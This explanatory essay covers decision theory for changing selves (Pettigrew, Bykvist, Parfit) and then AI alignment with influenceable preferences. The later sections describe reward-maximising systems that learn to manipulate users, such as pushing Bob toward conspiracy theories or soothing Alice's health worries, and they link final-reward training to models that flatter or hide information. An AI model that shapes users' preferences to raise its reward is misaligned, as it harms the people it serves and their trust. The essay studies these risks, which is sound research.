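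Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, contrasts ideals with attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person wants them satisfied only if she still holds them. Someone whose ideal is to be honest and healthy in ten years wants this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and lazy. Learning that she will stop caring about honesty would alarm her, but she would still want her future self to be honest.

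A craving conflicts with this sort of ideal. A smoker who is trying to quit may know exactly how much he will want a cigarette tonight and still hope that nobody gives him one. He rejects the wish before he has it and will probably reject it again after it passes.

Parenthood is harder because the new values last, and people who acquire them usually stand by them. Pettigrew, who wrote the book while deciding whether to adopt a child, has seen friends who once put their social lives first come to value time with their children more, without liking their friends any less. Paul argues that people can't foresee how a transformative experience like this will change their values. Even if they could, they would have two sets of considered values that favor different lives.

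### Looking for a value that does not change

We might try to treat every case like the ice cream example. Aneri, a character in Pettigrew's book, is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, so the conservation job suits her better. But if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

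We might say that Aneri values one thing throughout, which is getting whatever she approves of at the time. On this view she should join the police, but she should also accept any other change of values, however drastic, that would make her easier to satisfy, just as an agent that follows the future-reward rule should learn to hum. Pettigrew doubts that a person who was happy to do this would really value anything.

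Long projects are also a problem for this view. Another character, Chinara, badly wants to have written a novel. She doesn't value a half-written one, and she knows that once she finishes hers she will no longer care much about the achievement. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, yet it seems sensible for her to write the book.

A second approach relies on people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy reality television but wish she enjoyed Virginia Woolf, and the smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes. This approach gives a clear answer for the smoker, but not for a childless person who is glad to feel as she does and who, as a parent, would be equally glad to feel differently. Pettigrew also sees no reason why a preference about preferences should always win. Someone ashamed of liking reality television could resolve the conflict by changing her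 taste or by getting over the shame.

A third approach treats a change of values as a change of belief about which things are objectively more valuable. If a person knows that further evidence will convince her of something, she should normally believe it already. But someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms, and knows that in ten minutes she will be sure she is floating in space, needn't start believing it now. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires an extreme and implausible objectivism about value. Even people who accept it have to decide whether a given change of values is more like learning from evidence or more like the effect of a drug.

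### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as something like a company whose chief executive keeps changing. The present self makes the decisions, but makes them on behalf of all the selves, past, present and future. The worth of an option is a weighted average,

worth = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is what the resulting life is worth to the self at the first moment, u₂ is what it is worth to the self at the next, and so on. The weights a₁, a₂, … add up to 1. If the chooser isn't sure what will happen, she uses her present beliefs to calculate the expected value of this average.

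For Aneri, Pettigrew supposes these numbers, leaving her past selves out:

| | Worth to her now | Worth to her later, in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If Aneri weights her present and future selves equally, the police job is worth 6.5 and conservation 5, so she joins the police. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, the police job is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so she chooses conservation. She switches to conservation when the weight on her present self exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

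This calculation has the same form as the formula for projection bias. A person with an alpha of 0.4 makes the same choices as someone who forecasts perfectly but gives her present self a weight of 0.4. The first person is mistaken about what she will want, while the second knows what she will want and has decided how much that should count. An assistant that saw only their choices could not tell them apart. If it "corrected" the second person's choices for projection bias, it would override her deliberate decision to give weight to her present values.

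The right choice in cases like Aneri's depends on how much weight each self gets. To set the weights, Pettigrew borrows an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters between a person's earlier and later selves is how closely they are connected, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. A person may therefore give less weight to selves who are far away in time or who care about different things. Past selves can count too, particularly if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

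Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who can commit irrevocably to giving a tenth of his pension to charity when he retires. Fernando likes the idea now but knows that by then he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his retired self has different values and so deserves less weight. The more strongly the retired Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present ones and the less weight he gets. Discounting protects Fernando's present values only if the weight falls fast enough. If the objection doubles in strength while its weight falls by a quarter, its influence still grows by half.

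Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives Fernando little help. On Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either choice. The advice about closeness is more specific but not always good. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows she will want to give it to charity when she retires. The argument from closeness implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the retired Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. The formula can accommodate this only if someone has already judged whose values are better.

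Another difficulty Pettigrew discusses is that the average can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. In one example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every point, this person would value being Sophie's parent at 2 and not adopting at 1, so adopting wins. But the parent's feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter would shift over the years, as it became clearer which Sophie was. When the chooser averages the values of those more detailed outcomes, adopting comes to 0 and loses. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, which would be hard for a person and perhaps for a machine.

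### One scale for two selves

Aneri's average also makes sense only if her future self's 10 is on the same scale as her present self's 3. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. We can measure one self's utilities by offering gambles. If we set Aneri's best outcome at 100 and her worst at 0, and she is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome is worth 60 to her. But we could double all the numbers for her future police self without changing any choice that self would make. The police job would then be worth 20 to her later, and Aneri should join unless she gave her present self a weight above 15/17, or about 0.88.

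One popular way to compare the values of different selves sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining ever worse tortures. Another way is to find two things that each have the same value for both selves, such as eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla. This fails because the later Aneri would eat the ice cream as a police officer, and she values that whole life more than she used to.

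Pettigrew suggests that the later self could instead compare how much her valuation of one life has changed with how far apart she used to rate two others. Aneri might judge that her valuation of a certain life has risen by as much as she once preferred one of two other lives to the other. Two such judgements would fix both the zero and the unit. But she would have to remember accurately how much she once cared about things, and the disputes over patients' ratings of their own health show how hard it is to check whether a person is using a scale as she did before.

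A machine that learns from choices has the same problem. The standard formula for choices multiplies the difference in utility by β, the reliability of the chooser, so choices reveal only the product of the two. If a new parent starts choosing quiet holidays more consistently than she ever chose long walks, her choices alone can't show whether she cares more about her holidays than she used to or has just become more decisive.

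### Preferring whatever one did not choose

Bykvist gives an example in which a person's preferences oppose whatever she does. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and wish she were married. One set of numbers that fits the story is

| | Worth of being married | Worth of being single |
|---|---|---|
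| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

A woman deciding whether to marry can't settle the question by asking which life she would prefer, because she would prefer marriage if she stayed single and single life if she married. Bykvist argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while living it. She would dislike her marriage (−2) and like her single life (6), so she should stay single, even though she would then rate marriage even higher. How she would feel about a life she isn't living doesn't affect how good that life would be for her.

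This means giving up a principle that seems almost undeniable: if a person would prefer life A to life B whichever she led, then A is better for her. Suppose that in life A she would rate A at 0 and B at −2, where 0 is indifference, and that in life B she would rate A at 8 and B at 6. She prefers A in both cases, but she would be indifferent to A while living it and would like B while living it, so it is hard to see how A could be better for her. Bykvist judges each life by how she would feel about it while living it, and rejects the principle. The reply to the objection that she would regret choosing B is that her rating of her whole life already includes any regret she feels in it.

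Pettigrew's average likewise counts only what each self thinks of the life it gets, which helps explain why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument. Deborah, another character, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will probably develop cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did. But if she waits, she will love the other child just as much. Her later selves would be equally pleased either way, so her present wish for a healthy child is decisive, and she should wait.

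Unlike Pettigrew, Bykvist gives no weight to the self who is choosing. Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and leaves conflicts over time and the creation of new desires for a fuller theory. Without such a theory, comparing lives in this way would favour any change that made a person love the life she ended up with.

### Tying oneself to the mast

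In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. A decision like this, in which a person restricts what she can do later, is called a precommitment.

The case for obeying the calm Ulysses is strong. His wish to steer towards the Sirens will last only as long as the song, and acting on it would destroy everything else he cares about. A smoker can make a similar case by averaging over his craving and calm selves, weighted by time. Suppose he craves cigarettes for a tenth of the day, and having one is worth 20 to him when he craves it and −3 when he is calm. Its average worth is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7, so he does better to lock the cigarettes away, even when the craving is counted in proportion to the time it lasts.

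If the cigarette were worth 40 to him during the craving, the average would be 1.3, and he should leave the packet within reach. Some people will take this as a reason not to average at all. Pettigrew could answer that the craving self's values are so far from the calm self's that it deserves less weight than its share of time. The example also gives a practical reason for caution, because calm smokers underestimate their cravings. A smoker who expected the cigarette to be worth 20 when it would be worth 40 would bind himself because of a bad forecast.

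A perfect forecast would remove that worry but not the deeper one that calm people aren't always right. A woman may plan to give birth without pain relief and then ask for it during labour. Her pain is as powerful as any craving, but she now knows what it is like, and few people would want a midwife to hold her to the plan. The smoker's later wish counts for less, mainly because he will disown it again tomorrow, whereas she may well be glad that the midwife listened.

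Precommitment is harder to defend when the later change of mind is lasting. Pettigrew retells a case of Parfit's about a young Russian socialist, Pyotr, who signs a document that will give the estates he inherits to the peasants. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, having grown conservative, he asks her to cancel it. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thinks Anna should still refuse, because in an important sense the older man is not the one to whom she made the promise.

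Many readers agree about Anna, but perhaps because they prefer the young man's politics. Suppose instead that a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give land away, and later came to care about the peasants. This story has the same structure, but it is much less tempting to say that she should hold him to his youthful instructions.

An AI assistant could find itself in Anna's position. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, her precaution is useless, but if it always holds her to the earlier one, she can't change her mind. The assistant could wait a day for any passing craving to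 fade, then ask whether she still wants to drop the instruction.

### When the assistant can change what people want

Unlike Ulysses' crew, Alice's assistant could also soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her works better. She would then end up truly content with her burgers, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

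Carroll and colleagues build this possibility into a formal model. The usual model of a learning agent has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. They add the user's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. With x for the situation and a for the system's action, the rule for what happens next becomes

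T(x′,θ′ | x,θ,a)

The model gives the probability that action a leads to situation x′ and cognitive state θ′. Because the action can change θ, the system can alter the user who will judge it. The model doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate the system. A case is called "normatively ambiguous" when no single way of behaving is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

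Their main example is Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories. Showing him conspiracy theories for the first time is worth −100 by his original standards, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at 100. Suppose showing him nothing is always worth 0 and the system has five turns.

| Who judges | Conspiracies every turn | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each turn | 300 | 0 |
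| Bob as he ends up | 500 | 0 |
| Bob as he starts out | −500 | 0 |

The top row is *real-time reward*, the first of eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. Recommenders trained to maximise total clicks come close to it, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Under this notion, influencing Bob is worthwhile from the third turn onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for users with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the user if doing so gives it a higher long-run average reward than it could ever get by leaving her unchanged.

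*Final reward*, in the second row, lets the user judge everything afterwards. People often see more clearly in hindsight, so this seems attractive, but it also lets the system ignore all earlier objections. In Bob's case, manipulation increases the reward even if there is only one turn. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished replies resembles this approach, which may help explain why such models sometimes flatter users or hide information.

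*Initial reward*, in the third row, protects Bob only if he starts out hating conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the value in the bottom row is 500 instead of −500, and the system feeds him conspiracies forever. If he loses interest, its best move is to win him back. Serving only present wishes can therefore lock people in. Collecting fresh preferences from time to time may not help, because once Bob is locked in, he would ask for more conspiracies.

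Serving a person's initial wishes can also change him. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and then keeps urging him to remain one, even though he loses 10 per turn by his new standards.

The *natural shifts* approach evaluates each moment by the preferences the person would have had then if the system had not existed. This allows people to grow, but only as much as they would have grown without the system. A therapy chatbot would have to judge its success by the outlook its user would have had without therapy. Derek would still become an unhappy poet, because without the system he would have kept wanting to be one.

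*Constrained real-time reward* lets the system satisfy people's current preferences, provided that those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples it leaves the system nothing to do. A *myopic* system, which looks only one turn ahead, leaves the original Bob alone because the first conspiracy lowers the reward by 100. But it always chooses clickbait, which pleases people now and erodes their trust later. A system that looks further ahead would avoid this, and this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

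Designers could also choose a *privileged reward*, a single standard they consider correct, such as what the user would want if she had no cognitive biases. If they choose well, the system may behave well, but they can't learn from the model which standard to choose. Derek's case shows that pursuing a preference can drive a person away from it, even if it was the right one to serve.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last notion, *ParetoUD*, themselves. The system may act only in ways that every self the user could become would rate at least as highly as having no system at all. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching a skill that all the user's possible selves would value. But an objection from any one of them rules out an action. The original Bob objects to the conspiracies, so the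 system does nothing, and the researchers accept that inaction will often be the only option left.

They conclude that designers will have to either accept excessive caution or judge which influence is acceptable. Designers can't make that judgement from the rewards alone. Suppose the system plays Bob difficult music instead, which he hates on first hearing and then loves. The rewards are the same as before, −100 followed by 100 a turn, but many people would now say the system had done him a favour.

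### Which changes are legitimate?

Some researchers think this problem comes from treating preferences as the target of alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of outcomes leaves out. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

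This partly helps with Alice. If a good assistant doesn't mislead people about their health, it must not falsely reassure her, however grateful she would be later. The standard limits how the assistant treats her, so it still applies if her wants change. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant should order the burger, since two good human assistants might disagree about that. The values of the people who agree on the standards will also change, partly under the influence of AI.

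Others have tried to say directly which changes of value are acceptable. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts a series of essays from the claim that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. A system that perfectly preserved everyone's present values would fail this standard because it would hold back legitimate changes too.

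One proposed criterion is how far people direct the change themselves. In Pettigrew's book, Giang is a very serious man who would like to be a little less serious, and he could change by spending time with his more playful friend Gail. That looks legitimate, whereas Bob did nothing to seek out his new opinions. The criterion is less helpful for Fernando, because both the earlier self who signs the pension agreement and the later self who wants to escape it can claim the right to direct his life. It is also unclear how the criterion applies to parents, who choose to have a child but don't choose each change in their values that follows.

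One alternative is to ask people whether they approve of a change. This has the same fault as final reward, because the change can itself produce the approval, as the debate over "nudges" shows. A nudge makes people more likely to choose an option by changing how it is presented, for example by putting healthy food at the top of a menu. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a government that nudges someone who wants to stay childless into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge counts as legitimate by this test.

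The natural solution is to require that a person approve of a change both before and after it. That would protect the person who wants to stay childless, but it would also forbid some changes that people later treasure, such as Bob's taste for difficult music. Even approval at both times can be a poor guide. A reader might slightly prefer a bleak novel to a cheerful one and be glad afterwards to have chosen it, even though it made her miserable and the cheerful one would have delighted her.

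*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shifted over time. It argues that an AI system should follow a shift that reflects better-formed preferences, but perhaps not one that occurs because someone has stopped weighing all the information in front of them. To apply this, a system would need to know what caused the shift, and a record of choices doesn't contain that.

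Asking people about their preferences can influence those preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reworded the question that people answered when comparing two paths. They wanted the answers to fit a particular model of choice, but the new wording also moved the answers significantly towards a different model. A developer who surveys users to find out whether a system has changed their preferences may therefore change those preferences slightly further.

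These effects can also build up across a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers often align a system with a fixed set of values, and that personalised assistants target each user's present preferences, although values drift over time and between generations. When a system's recommendations shape its future training data, users also become more alike. Millions of people could then be locked into similar preferences, with no neighbour whose different tastes might make them reconsider.

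*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes governing a system's influence on people's preferences directly. It argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences can succeed by shaping those preferences. One approach might be to cap how far a system may shift someone's preferences from where they would have gone without it. The cap would have to cover the total shift as well as each step, because a system could otherwise lead Bob to conspiracy theories in small steps. Unlike constrained real-time reward, this would leave some room for a system to be useful. But the cap would not depend on why Bob's preferences move, so one tight enough to keep him from becoming a conspiracy theorist could also keep him from learning to love difficult music.
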